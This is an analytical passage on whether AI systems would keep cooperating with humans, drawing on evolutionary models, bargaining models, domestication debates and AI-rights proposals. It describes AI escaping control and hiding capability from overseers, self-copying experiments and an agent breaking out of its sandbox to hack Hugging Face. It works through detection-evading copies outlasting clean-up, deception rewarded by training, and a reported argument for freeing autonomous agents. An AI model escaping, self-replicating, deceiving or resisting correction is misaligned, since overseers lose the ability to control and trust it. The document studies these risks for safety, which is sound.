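A keeper who controls breeding changes the population even if that is not the aim. The breeder's equation, which animal breeders use to predict the result, can be written as

R = i × h² × σ

R is the change in a trait's average over one generation, and σ is the trait's standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ. The heritability h² is the share of those differences that parents reliably pass on. The selection intensity i depends on how few individuals the keeper allows to breed.

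Breeding only the tamest 4.5% of male foxes and 20% of females gives an average selection intensity (i) of about 1.75. Trut estimated that genes explained about 35% of the variation in how the foxes reacted to people. If all of that genetic variation were the kind that parents reliably pass on, average tameness would have risen by 0.6 standard deviations per generation at first.

If an AI keeper allowed only the more compliant half of people to have children, i would be 0.8. With a heritability of 0.3, average compliance would rise by 0.24 standard deviations per generation. After ten generations, or about 250 years, the average person would be more compliant than 99% of people today. This calculation assumes that heritability stays constant, and 0.3 is only a plausible value for a personality trait. It also leaves out faster methods such as choosing embryos, editing genes or controlling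 what children learn.

A keeper's purpose would determine how people changed over generations. Fighting bulls, which were bred to stay aggressive, have kept larger brains than dairy cows. An AI system that enjoyed conversation might favour curious and argumentative people. One that kept people out of respect would do best to let them choose their own partners, as conservationists do with gorillas. Almost any other keeper would find compliance useful, because people who resist are harder to keep.

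Many of the first people kept would also leave no descendants in captivity. Most of the wild otters at Belyaev's institute left none there, although nobody was deliberately selecting for tolerance of captivity. If some people could not bear to raise children under a keeper's rules, the next generation would come from those who could.

### Whether the keeper's preference would last

An AI lineage that wanted to look after people might still lose to rivals that did not. The comparison of two AI-run states suggested that this depends largely on how many resources the care takes.

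Keepers who treat their animals better can lose business to those who don't, as may have happened in British pig farming. In 1999 Britain banned sow stalls, metal crates so narrow that a pregnant pig cannot turn round. Farmers in most of Europe could still use them and sell pork in Britain. Over the next decade Britain's breeding herd shrank by about 40%, and imports rose. A strong pound and outbreaks of swine fever and foot-and-mouth disease also contributed, so the ban's own effect is uncertain. The pressure eased only when the European Union restricted stalls for all its members in 2013. If AIs kept humans, an agreement that bound every AI lineage would work better than one lineage's good intentions, provided that somebody could enforce it.

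People can more easily keep animals out of preference when they don't rely on those animals to compete. A haulage firm that kept its horses out of affection would have lost its customers to firms with trucks. A woman who keeps a horse for weekend riding spends money on it but doesn't risk her job. People could keep horses after 1960 because they had spare income and the law protected them. AI systems might have similar freedom to keep humans if their own position were secure, but much less if they were fighting for energy and chips.

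The Amish, Christian communities in North America that restrict modern machinery, are an exception. Many of their farmers still plough with horses, which helped to preserve the Percheron, a draft breed. Horses make their farms less productive, yet the Amish population has roughly doubled every 20 years and now exceeds 400,000. The whole community enforces the limits on machinery, and its members also have large families and spend modestly. Other Americans buy their goods and protect them from attack. A preference for keeping a weaker species can therefore spread even if it makes the keepers less productive, provided that it is tied to other habits that help them multiply and that nobody stronger wants their land.

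A dominant species may stay fond of a weaker one and still change it into something very different. Humans have enjoyed the company of dogs for more than 14,000 years, and in that time they have bred some descendants of wolves into pugs. An AI lineage that stayed fond of humans for as long could change people as much, and much faster if it could redesign them.

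## Whether AI systems will go on needing humans

Trade, merger and usefulness as livestock protect a weaker species only while the stronger one benefits. Cicadas kept *Hodgkinia* until a fungus could do its job, and American farmers kept horses until they could buy tractors. People who hope for lasting cooperation with advanced AI and people who expect AI to displace humans disagree about how long AI systems will need anything that humans supply.

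### Reciprocity and the coral

Selfish individuals can cooperate if they meet repeatedly and repay one another, or if a reputation for helping brings them help from others. Hendrycks accepts that this might work between people and AI systems of similar ability, but only while people can benefit the systems. People rarely cooperate with ravens, which have little to offer in return. AI systems could go on cooperating among themselves without people.

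He does propose one arrangement that might keep people involved. Many AI systems, with human help, would band together to restrain any single system that tried to seize power. This coalition might turn against people if it could manage without them, so he looks for a way to keep it dependent on them, using reef-building corals as an example. The algae inside a coral pass it as much as 90% of the organic material they make from sunlight, and the coral gives them shelter and the compounds they need. Developers could similarly make the spread of AI systems depend on people, for instance by designing systems that work properly only while people are doing well.

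Hendrycks himself points out the weakness of making AI systems depend on humans. The coral and its algae each supply something the other lacks, but AI systems would work better without the need that developers had added, so selection would favour any copy that lost it. If one copy in a million lost the dependence and therefore spread 1% faster at each round of copying, copies like it would make up half the population after about 1,400 rounds, or after about 145 rounds if the advantage were 10%. Hendrycks therefore recommends the measure only for the short term, until people have a better idea of how to live with AI.

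### Cowen's request for a model

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, an April 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen criticized Hendrycks for drawing an extreme conclusion from verbal arguments alone. He wanted a formal model, of the kind common in evolutionary biology and economics, and named two things it should include.

People copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, so for a while AI systems will evolve to please people. People can also tie an AI system's rewards to its results, as employers do with staff. In economic theory, this gets the employer the best possible result if the worker does not mind risk, but a worker who dislikes risk will do too little. If AI systems did nothing at all, people might stop investing in them.

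Cowen limited both points to the early period, when people still decide which systems to copy and pay. Hendrycks worries mainly about what comes later. A useful model would therefore have to show what ends the early period, and two models from November 2026 give conditions for that ending.

### A bargain compared with the world before AI

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, treats humanity and the AI population as two parties that divide one unit of resources. People get a share x, and their payoff is

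1 − e^(−sx)

where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had everything (x = 1) and s was 1, which gives a payoff of about 0.63. If AI makes resources three times as productive for people, they need only a third of them to be as well off as before. The share they need for this is x_h, and it equals 1/s.

The AI side produces κ(1 − x), where κ is its capability, as long as people receive enough to maintain the labour, institutions and infrastructure it relies on. If they receive less, its output drops to a fraction θ of that amount, where θ measures the AI side's independence. At θ = 0 it can produce nothing without people, and at θ = 1 it does not need them.

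Suppose the AI side cares nothing for people. It could produce κθ by keeping everything and doing without them, or κ(1 − x) by leaving them a share x. It gains from the second choice only if x is below 1 − θ. People gain only if x is above x_h. An agreement that leaves both better off can therefore exist only if

x_h < 1 − θ

and 1 − θ must also exceed the smaller share that keeps up human labour and institutions. Capability has dropped out of the condition, because κ multiplies both of the AI side's options. An AI population that became 1,000 times as capable but stayed just as dependent would have the same reason to leave people a share. The table shows the most people could get if AI made resources three times as productive for them.

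| Independence of the AI side (θ) | Largest share it would leave to people | People's payoff at that share, compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 144% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 123% |
| 0.67 | 33% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 71% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 22% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

People might get much less than this, because the division also depends on what would happen if talks broke down. An AI population could then outbid people for land, energy and materials, or fight them for these. If a breakdown would leave people with half of what they had before AI, an AI side with nearly all the bargaining power could hold them to that half, even if it depended on them completely. Both sides would prefer this agreement to a breakdown, but people would be worse off than if AI had never existed. Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of values. A mutually beneficial agreement was possible in 62.3% of them, but the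 two sides reached one in only 36.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges of values he chose, so they are not probabilities.

People's share rises when several AI systems compete for their help, though never above 1 − θ. But if several groups of people can supply the same help, they undercut one another, as the surplus shadowbirds did, and each gets only what it would if talks failed. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls what the AI side needs. These people stay better off than before AI until θ passes 0.92, even if the AI side does not care about them. For the other 95% to stay better off, the AI side must already care a great deal about them at θ = 0.5, mainly because Mohseni assumes that they bargain from a weaker position and would lose more in a conflict.

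People would also have leverage if they could do enough damage. With a fully independent AI side and s = 3, they would need to be able to destroy more than a third of its potential output. As that output grew, the same amount of damage would be a smaller share of it. An AI population that paid people only to avoid this damage would be better off without them, so it would have a reason to disarm them.

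Once both kinds of leverage are gone, people stay as well off as before only if the AI side values their payoff for its own sake. Let α be the weight it puts on their payoff, with 1 − α on its own goal. At θ = 1, α must be at least

κx_h / (κx_h + 0.63)

With s = 3, this is 35% when κ is 1, 84% when κ is 10 and 99.8% when κ is 1,000. The units for the two payoffs affect the exact percentages but not the rise towards 100%, which depends on the assumption that a more capable AI always finds more valuable uses for extra resources, compared with what people could do with them. When Mohseni dropped that assumption, none of his combinations needed a weight as high as 90%.

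The care would also have to survive selection. An AI variant that leaves people a third of its resources grows more slowly than one that leaves them nothing. The generous variant can keep up only if the expected penalty for the selfish one is at least a third of its resources. If monitors caught 60% of the selfish variants and took half of their resources, the expected penalty would be 30%, and the selfish variants would spread. Losing customers or being retired by developers also counts as a penalty, so Cowen's point about pleasing people fits the model, but only while people can still impose such penalties.

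People might want to stop the transition before they lose their leverage, but Mohseni finds two problems with this. First, AI systems that expect to become stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms, so people may halt a change that both sides would have preferred if the promise were binding. Second, if people would halt any system they knew to be highly capable, such a system does better by hiding its ability even if it cares about people, so hiding would not be evidence of bad intentions.

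The argument depends on the assumption that θ rises with capability, which Mohseni defends but does not derive. The assumption could be false if new tasks for people kept appearing as machines took over the old ones. The model also sets a high standard, since it shows when people would be worse off than before AI and does not estimate how many people there would be. At θ = 0.8, people could still have 71% of their former payoff, which would be a serious loss but not extinction.

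### Two populations over generations

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) tracks the sizes of the human and AI populations. One unit of AI population is the computing power needed to run one copy of a standard model. Copies that share the same training and infrastructure form a lineage. In each cycle of training and use, a copy either devotes a share c of its resources to a service for people or puts all its resources into making more copies. A lineage is defined by f, the share of its copies that serve people.

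Helping people slows an AI lineage's growth, and if everyone benefits from the help, rival lineages gain as much from it as the one that provides it. Helping gives a lineage an advantage when its copies fail. In each cycle, there is a probability p that something such as a software fault or a power cut disables all of a lineage's copies at once. People can restore the copies with capacity h_H, and the lineage can restore itself with capacity h_A. If people mostly restore the copies that have helped them, helping works like insurance. A lineage that never helped people and could not repair itself would grow fastest between failures, but the first failure would wipe it out unless people restored it by mistake.

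Let a be people's accuracy, meaning the chance that they restore a copy that served them. They restore a copy that did not with probability 1 − a. The value of f that gives the fastest long-run growth is then

f = p/c − (1 − p) × [(1 − a) + h_A/h_H] / (2a − 1)

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is above one. The term p/c is the value of the insurance, which is higher when failures are common and service is cheap. The rest is what a lineage can get without paying for it, either because people restore the wrong copies or because it can repair itself. The table gives f when failures strike in 2% of cycles and the service takes 10% of a copy's resources.

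| People's accuracy | AI cannot repair itself | AI's repair capacity is 10% of people's | AI's repair capacity is 20% of people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0 |
| 90% | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, AI lineages stop serving people long before they become independent. Once they can do about a fifth as much repair as people can, serving people is not worthwhile at any level of accuracy.

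Whether people survive is a further question. Lo and Zhao assume that copies that serve people speed up human population growth, that copies working only for themselves slow it, and that both effects increase as AI becomes more abundant compared with people. If there is no limit to that influence, the human population survives only if f exceeds

harm / (harm + benefit)

where the two terms are the effects of equal amounts of selfish and helpful activity. If these are equally strong, half of all copies must serve people, and the table never gets above 20%. If the benefit is nine times the harm, 10% is enough. Below the required share, people eventually die out, provided that the AI population can grow faster than they do without their help. Selection can therefore favour some service to people but too little to keep them alive.

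In the model, people have some protection when AI lineages cannot repair themselves at all. If the human population shrinks, fewer people can make repairs, so later failures cut the AI population back and people can recover. In one simulation the two populations rose and fell this way repeatedly, and the AI population never drove people to extinction, even though too few copies were serving them.

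AI lineages with some ability to repair themselves could grow while people declined, and the outcome then depended heavily on chance. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, in which a larger human population could make more repairs, so serving people became more worthwhile. In 52% of them, the share of copies that served people rose above the required level within ten human generations, and people were safe after that. One successful run had five failures in the first generation, while one unsuccessful run had only one. The extra failures helped people by holding back the AI population until the human population had grown.

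Lo and Zhao also explain why the dependence might not last. A lineage can spend resources on its own repair capacity instead of on service, and selection switches abruptly to self-repair once that gives more protection for the same resources. If the number of human repairers is fixed, growth in the AI population alone can have a similar effect, because each copy gets less help and its own capacity matters more by comparison. People may also stop checking which systems deserve help. Checking takes effort, and if people who don't check benefit as much as those who do, the ones who check leave fewer descendants.

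The most hopeful result in the paper is close to Cowen's suggestion. If people also reward helpful copies in normal times, they can make service worthwhile without any failures. A reward of B, as a share of what a copy normally earns, makes it best for all copies to serve if

(2a − 1)B ≥ c

If accuracy is 90% and the service takes 10% of a copy's resources, a reward of 12.5% is enough. People seem able to provide that today, but they could continue only while they had resources of their own that AI lineages could use to make more copies.

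The insurance argument depends on failures that disable a whole lineage and that people can repair better than the lineage can. Nobody has the data to estimate how often such failures would occur. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations from ranges they considered illustrative and assumed that AI could not repair itself. The share of helpful copies was high enough for people in only 2.4% of the combinations. A reward of 20% raised this to 36.4%, and more favourable ranges for all four main quantities raised it to 99.7% without any reward. These figures depend too heavily on the chosen ranges to serve as forecasts. The extinction results also depend on an unexplained assumption that self-directed AI activity harms people more as AI becomes more abundant.

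### What comparative advantage can pay for

According to Mohseni, the economics writer Noah Smith argues that most people could have well-paid jobs even if AI were better than them at everything, because the total amount of AI is limited. This is economists' standard reply to the claim that people would have nothing to offer.

For example, suppose that in an hour a machine can write 1,000 pages of code or pick 10 kilograms of fruit, and a person can write one page or pick one kilogram. The machine is better at both, but it writes 100 fewer pages of code for each kilogram it picks. Its owner therefore gains by paying a person anything up to the value of 100 pages for each kilogram, and the person can earn far more by picking fruit than by writing code. This is comparative advantage, and it depends on machine time being scarce.

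Smith notes an exception. If people can turn energy into more computing, starving humans to make more AI might be profitable. The economist Pascual Restrepo concludes that once machines can do every task, wages fall to the cost of the computing that could replace the worker.

A trade can benefit both sides and still leave one of them hungry, as figures from earlier sections illustrate. An adult eats about 2.9 kilowatt-hours of food a day. Good wheat fields yield 0.4 watts per square metre, so growing that food takes about 300 square metres. Solar panels on the same land would produce about 36 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day, so a landowner who could sell the electricity would want at least that much in exchange for the food. If a machine could do a person's ten hours of work with 10 kilowatt-hours, nobody would pay the person more than that. If an AI system paid 8, it would save 2 and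 the person would gain 8, but 8 kilowatt-hours would buy less than a quarter of a day's food.

The person could earn enough to eat only if the machine used more than 3.6 kilowatts to do the same work. The machine's power use is hypothetical, and the calculation leaves out the machine's price, which Smith argues would keep wages higher while chips and robots are expensive. The calculation also assumes that solar power is the best use of the land, which would not be true while there was plenty of desert to build on. But it does show that people could gain from trade and still not earn enough to live on.

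People who owned the 300 square metres could grow their own food and would not need a wage. The economist Robin Hanson similarly suggested in 2009 that humans could live on income from what they own, under laws that everyone accepts. That raises the question of why AI systems would respect human property.

### Contracts, property and restraint

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that AI systems would have more reason to respect other people's rights if they had some of their own. As Mohseni summarises their argument, the rights to make contracts and hold property would let humans and AI systems trade repeatedly to the benefit of both, so each would lose future trade by attacking the other.

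Suppose an AI system gains 5 units a year from trade with people and expects to trade for 30 years. If it could illegally seize property worth 100 units, but doing so would end the trade, it would do better to keep trading, which is worth 150. If it came to need people less and gained only 2 units a year, the trade would be worth 60, and it would do better to seize the property. A court could still deter it with a penalty of more than 40 units, as long as the court could collect.

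Salib and Goldstein recognise this limit and set aside the most capable systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans". Their proposal therefore best suits the years when AI systems can make deals but still need people. It could also matter later if laws and habits from that period lasted.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) extends the legal approach by arguing that a framework of rights may be necessary before people can negotiate with advanced AI for mutual gain. It compares conflicts between people and AI systems with conflicts between human rights, which courts resolve by weighing one right against another. It also tries to reconcile AI rights with the ability to switch systems off, which would keep some of the leverage in Mohseni's model.

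*Against Coercion* (2026) would go further and give each AI system permanent ownership of its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and of the computing power it needs to exist. It argues that AI systems would keep to a social contract partly because it protected them from one another, a reason that does not depend on their needing people. But such a contract would not have to include humans, just as people's laws against theft do not protect a squirrel's store of nuts. Humans would be safer if a system that broke its agreements with them got a bad reputation among other AI systems. And if people could never take a system's computing power away, they would lose one of the few sanctions they now have.

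In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), the researcher Matthew Barnett suggests that AI agents may soon seek autonomy, for instance by copying themselves out of their developers' control. Instead of a focus on preventing this, he proposes legal freedoms for such agents, so that they have less reason to deceive people. Mohseni also credits him with the argument that an AI that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them. Slave owners, for example, coerced people because they wanted their labour.

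Mohseni accepts this for people who want only food and comfort, if the AI systems have limited goals and can reach them without taking anything people have. But Barnett's argument rules out only one motive for harm, and AI systems could still compete with people for resources. An AI lineage that wanted human farmland for solar panels would harm people without needing them, as the pigs in Hawaii harm the native birds. Many people would also want to keep the power to correct AI systems, and a system with any goal of its own has a reason to resist correction. In Mohseni's model, the more effective human oversight is, the more an AI system has to care about people to accept that oversight.

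### What AI systems need from people now

At present AI systems depend on people for chips, electricity, repairs and most decisions about what to work on. Advanced chips come from a few factories, most of them in Taiwan. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, knows how to make the lithography machines these factories use, each of which has more than 100,000 parts. People build and run the mines, power stations and transmission lines. Robots do much of the work inside a chip factory, but people maintain the robots.

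AI systems can come to need humans less for some repairs while still needing them for others. In 2024 Meta described 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips. Unexpected interruptions occurred about once every three hours, and hardware caused about three-quarters of them. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, and staff had to step in substantially only three times. In Lo and Zhao's terms, the system could already restore itself after most small failures. But the software could not have replaced a burnt-out chip or restarted the power station.

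AI systems also do a growing part of research, including research on their own future. OpenAI reported running about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous unsolved question about fluid flow, in September 2026. AI helped produce the papers behind both models above. Mohseni used Anthropic's Claude for literature searches, mathematical analysis and drafting. Lo and Zhao used ChatGPT and Claude to extend their model, derive several results and prepare drafts. People directed the work and checked the results in both cases, and Lo and Zhao say the original idea was entirely theirs.

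AI systems could do most of the work and still depend on people. If they did 99% of the tasks in making chips and nobody did the rest, there would be no new chips. Mohseni's θ measures what AI could produce without people, so it can stay near zero while AI's share of the work rises towards 100%, then jump when machines take over the last few tasks. A forecast based on AI's share of the work could therefore miss the point at which people lose their leverage.

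How much AI systems need humans also depends on the period considered. A data centre with its own power supply might run unattended for days, so over a week its independence could be close to 1. If 9% of its chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would be gone in a little over seven years, and fewer than 1% would be left after 50. An AI lineage that planned far ahead would need people for longer than one that cared only about the next few months, unless it could build robots to run the whole supply chain from mine to data centre.

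AI systems could also need some humans without needing all of them. About 80 million people work in energy and chip-making, roughly 1% of humanity. Even if all of them were indispensable, an AI lineage could meet their terms and offer the rest of humanity nothing, as in Mohseni's example of the 5%. Governments could bargain on behalf of more people by controlling chip exports and connections to the electricity grid, and some already restrict chip sales. Whether everyone else benefited would then depend on how those governments treated them.

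## Who controls the copying of AI systems, and how fast they change

In the models of Mohseni and of Lo and Zhao, an AI lineage that gives up resources for people declines relative to its rivals unless it gets something back. Whether selection would work this way in practice depends on who decides which systems to copy. Developers and their customers decide now, and they could keep choosing systems that serve them.

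### What makes a population Darwinian

Hendrycks's argument rests on Lewontin's three conditions of variation, inheritance and unequal spread. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems could meet all three. But dairy cows also meet them when a farmer breeds only from the best milkers, as did Belyaev's foxes, which became friendlier.

Boudry and Friederich use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's scheme, which treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. Populations differ in how faithfully individuals copy themselves, whether success comes from an individual's own features or from luck, and whether a small change in design usually has a small effect. Bacteria that evolve resistance to a drug are a typical Darwinian population. Empires that grow without producing offspring are marginal cases, as are most computer viruses, which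 spread but do not vary.

AI systems are also far from the typical case of natural selection. Developers take ideas from one another, so the lines of descent are tangled, and they often replace large parts of a design at once. Most importantly, engineers have some idea of what a change will do, and they choose which versions to keep. Boudry and Friederich think this choice matters more than the source of the changes, since even random variation can produce obedient systems if people keep only the obedient ones.

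Critics accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, which cover any kind of selection, but his prediction of selfish AI follows only if the selection is blind.

In the earlier example, users copied lawbreaking agents 20% more often than the others. Developers could counter this as a breeder would, by inspecting the agents and discarding every lawbreaker they catch. If they catch one in six each round, the lawbreakers' share stays at 10%. If they catch half, it falls to about 6% after one round and below 1% after five. This works only while developers can tell lawbreakers from other agents by inspecting them.

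### AI as the domesticated side

Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Lord and colleagues object that domestic species arose from a wider range of relations than human control, but the argument here depends on who does the selecting. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates, whereas AI systems are fully domesticated. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other systems and making slightly altered copies of itself.

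A domesticated animal or AI system can still be dangerous. Breeders made many dogs gentle but some aggressive, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the traits will follow the breeder's aims, and that most customers and regulators will not want systems that resist orders.

Hendrycks expects competition between companies to defeat those aims. Boudry and Friederich counter that aviation became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, investigators found serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, though early critics had expected competition to erode its standards.

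The comparison between regulating AI and regulating nuclear reactors or aircraft has limits, some of which its proponents acknowledge. Nuclear regulators can concentrate on a few known dangers, such as a loss of coolant, while a general AI system could cause harm in many unrelated ways. Engineers also understand aircraft much better than they understand the inner workings of AI systems. Air passengers can die in a crash, so they have a strong reason to choose a safe airline. When a company buys an unsafe AI agent, most of the damage may fall on other people, which gives the company less reason to choose a safe one.

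### Breeding for intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry accept the distinction between controlled and blind selection, which they call the breeder and ecosystem scenarios, but doubt that AI will stay in the breeder scenario. Farmers selected cattle and maize for milk, meat and yield, and these traits did not make the animals or plants harder to control. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which people rely on to control other species. In two diagrams, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research shows control surviving generations of breeding in one case and eroding as test scores rise in the other.

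Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that ability does not bring a wish to dominate. Programmers have selected chess computers for playing strength for decades, and they now far outplay every human without having become harder to switch off. The example is weak, though, because a chess program can only choose moves. An AI agent that sends messages, spends money and writes software has more ways to get around its operators, and it might do so to finish a task they gave it, without any desire for power. Breeding AI systems for intelligence therefore makes escape more feasible, but that does not mean they would try to escape.

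The two sides also disagree about how close developers have come to the ecosystem scenario. Its clearest example is Tierra, a computer world in which small programs with no assigned goals copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved, followed by parasites of the parasites. Tierra's programs are confined to their computer, but they show that blind selection can produce exploitation from very simple beginnings.

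Müller and his co-authors think that newer methods are moving towards this kind of open evolution. They point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, uses an AI model to rewrite it, and tests the result. The agents can improve the coding skills they use to rewrite themselves. Boudry objects that this is still breeding, because people set the coding tests that determine which agents have successors.

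Open-weight models, whose learned numbers anyone can download, make the classification harder. Thousands of users can copy and alter such a model, and each selects for different things. Müller and his co-authors compare this to an ecology. Boudry compares it to the many farmers who bred medieval crops without a central plan. He adds that varied breeders should produce varied AI systems, as they produced varied dogs. If some users select systems that evade filters or attack computers, he blames bad breeders rather than blind evolution for the harm.

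He is probably right about the mechanism, but it is only somewhat reassuring. People with harmful aims can also produce dangerous lineages, and developers cannot recall copies of a model they have published. Having a variety of lineages does not remove the danger either, because one that copies itself without human help could outgrow all the others.

### Why imperfect control favours escape

*Getting Back to Nature* reviews how domesticated animals and plants become feral, meaning they return to living and breeding outside human control. Boudry and Friederich think AI systems could become feral too, if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power.

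AI systems that spread through unauthorised copying would be hard to remove, because removal favours the copies best at surviving it. Suppose there are a million unauthorised copies of an AI system, plus 100 copies of a variant that is harder to detect. In each round, every copy becomes ten, and then security teams destroy 95% of the ordinary copies and 80% of the variant. The number of ordinary copies halves each round, while the number of variant copies doubles.

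| Rounds | Ordinary copies | Hard-to-detect copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,000,100 |
| 7 | about 7,800 | 12,800 | about 20,600 |
| 14 | about 60 | 1,638,400 | about 1,638,500 |

After seven rounds of clean-up, the number of copies has fallen by 98%, and the teams would have good reason to think they were winning. After seven more rounds, there are more copies than at the start, and nearly all are hard to detect. The hard-to-detect variant would have had no advantage without the clean-up. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics in the same way, which is why Müller and his co-authors want humans to have complete control over AI copying.

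The calculation assumes that the defenders never improve. If they learned to destroy 95% of the variant too, its numbers would also fall. Boudry therefore expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe. He suggests using obedient AI systems to find the feral ones. He also notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts.

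The point about parasites is less reassuring for people than it sounds. A parasite that lives in only one species usually dies out with it, so it spreads best if enough hosts survive. Squirrelpox can kill nearly every red squirrel in a wood because it also lives in grey squirrels. An AI lineage that could run its own power stations would similarly lose little if people disappeared. Boudry mentions the large mammals that humans exterminated as an exception, but argues that feral AI would face capable AI opponents, not just large, slow-witted animals. His case then depends on the obedient systems staying obedient and at least as capable as the feral ones.

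### The letters of July 2026

In "Domesticated, not feral", a letter published in July 2026 in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, Boudry called the danger further off than Müller and two colleagues thought. Their reply focuses on whether human breeders could notice a problem in time.

They argue that people cannot read a complex system's tendencies from its inner workings, so they will have to judge it by its behaviour, and that testing behaviour can miss rare failures. For instance, a system that fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of completing a 10,000-task test without a failure. If customers then gave it a million tasks a day, it would fail about ten times a day.

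Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that breeders shaped dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. But dogs reproduce slowly, so a breeder who overlooked a dangerous trait had only a few dangerous puppies, whereas an AI developer can release millions of copies with the same flaw in one day.

Müller and his co-authors disagree more deeply with Boudry about deception. They think AI systems can learn to deceive during training and could use this to gain influence over people, and eventually to copy themselves with heritable changes. Boudry says that deception, as biologists use the word, serves the deceiver's survival or reproduction. Misleading wing patterns help a moth leave more offspring, but a language model gains nothing by misleading a user. In his view, it only imitates the deceptive people in the texts it learned from, as it might imitate a lover in a romance.

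This is a useful warning against assuming that a system that lies also wants to survive, but training can itself reward deception. If a system gets a better score whenever it persuades a tester that unfinished work is complete, training will strengthen that habit, even though the system has no offspring. Boudry answers that developers find such habits and train them out, but they can remove only the ones they find, which may leave the subtle ones.

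The authors had also asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals over a very long time, while AI systems have always been domesticated. The authors replied that their point was that the possible routes to a new animal-borne disease were known beforehand and stricter rules could have limited them. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes, and expects that predicting which feral AI systems would cause trouble would be just as hard.

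He also rejects their appeal to caution as a general rule, since delaying a technology has drawbacks too. He blames excessive caution about nuclear energy for tens of thousands of deaths from air pollution. But he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents, so the disagreement is more about how large the present danger is than about what to do.

### What AI systems have done so far

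AI systems have copied themselves in experiments. Müller and colleagues cite one from 2025 in which systems did so without an explicit instruction, and one from 2026 in which language models copied themselves to other computers without authorisation. They add that this behaviour did not arise through evolution, though it could make evolution outside human control possible. These experiments show only what AI systems can do under conditions that researchers chose, not that lineages of them exist on the internet.

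An agent system running on OpenAI's models broke out of its isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A reader of Boudry's essay cited the incident against him, stressing that the system had acted over a weekend without human intervention. The reader argued that such a system can act against people without malice if it is skilled at reaching its target.

This fits part of each side's case. The reader called the system's evasion of detection a form of self-preservation, but as Boudry would point out, selection over many generations did not produce it. But a system he would call domesticated still escaped its limits without anyone telling it to. A lineage that began to spread through such behaviour would not need to have evolved a drive for power first.

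Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a way to recognise the change from a tool to an evolving lineage. They would check an AI system and everything connected to it for five properties:

- It can start new copies of itself without human help.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code carry over to later copies.
- Something alters what carries over, for example when the system rewrites its own instructions.
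- Some versions do better than others because of test scores, sales, popularity or success in avoiding removal.
- It has access to the outside world, such as the internet, rented computers or robots.

Many agents already have some of these properties. Rana and Singh cite an agent that improved its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. Copying is the property that people can control most directly. An agent that rewrites its memory is still domesticated if its operator decides whether to run another copy, but it could become a Darwinian lineage if it could rent a computer and start a copy on its own.

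One proposal is to keep records of each system's descent and forbid agents from acquiring computers or deploying themselves. The abstract of *Evolvable AI*, reprinted by The Living Library, proposes treating model variants as genetic material and controlling their replication. Laboratories and cloud companies could apply such rules to their own machines, but applying them to people who run open-weight models at home would be much harder.

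### The Red Queen

Even if people keep the right to decide what gets copied, they may be too slow to use it well. Boudry expects the kind of drives seen in animals to arise only after very many rounds of blind selection. A million rounds would take 114 years if each lasted an hour, but less than two years if each lasted a minute. Copying and testing a large model may take much longer than a minute. But AI lineages could need fewer rounds than animals do, since they can pass on what they have learned and make changes by design.

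In what biologists call a Red Queen race, each species has to keep adapting because its opponents do. The name comes from the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. According to *Should we hail the Red King?*, Leigh Van Valen introduced the idea to explain patterns of extinction in the fossil record, and later stressed competition between species. When a host evolves a defence, for example, parasites that can overcome it spread. Hosts with another defence then do better, so both sides keep changing without becoming safer.

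Speed matters a great deal in such a race. If regulators revised their tests of AI systems every two years, and systems that could misbehave and still pass appeared three months after each revision, the tests would be out of date for 21 of every 24 months. Human genes change far too slowly to keep up, so people would have to rely on laws, software and other AI systems, which can change faster.

### The Red King

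In a mutualism, the slower-evolving partner can end up with the larger share of what the two produce together. Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann showed this in a 2003 model and called it the Red King effect.

An example with invented payoffs shows why. Each individual meets a partner from the other species and is either generous or selfish. The table lists the individual's payoffs.

| | Partner is generous | Partner is selfish |
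|---|---|---|
| Individual is generous | 3 | 2 |
| Individual is selfish | 4 | 0 |

An individual does better by being selfish towards a generous partner, but if both are selfish, neither gets anything. If a share g of the other species is generous, a generous individual gets 2 + g on average and a selfish one gets 4g, so being generous is better when g is below two-thirds.

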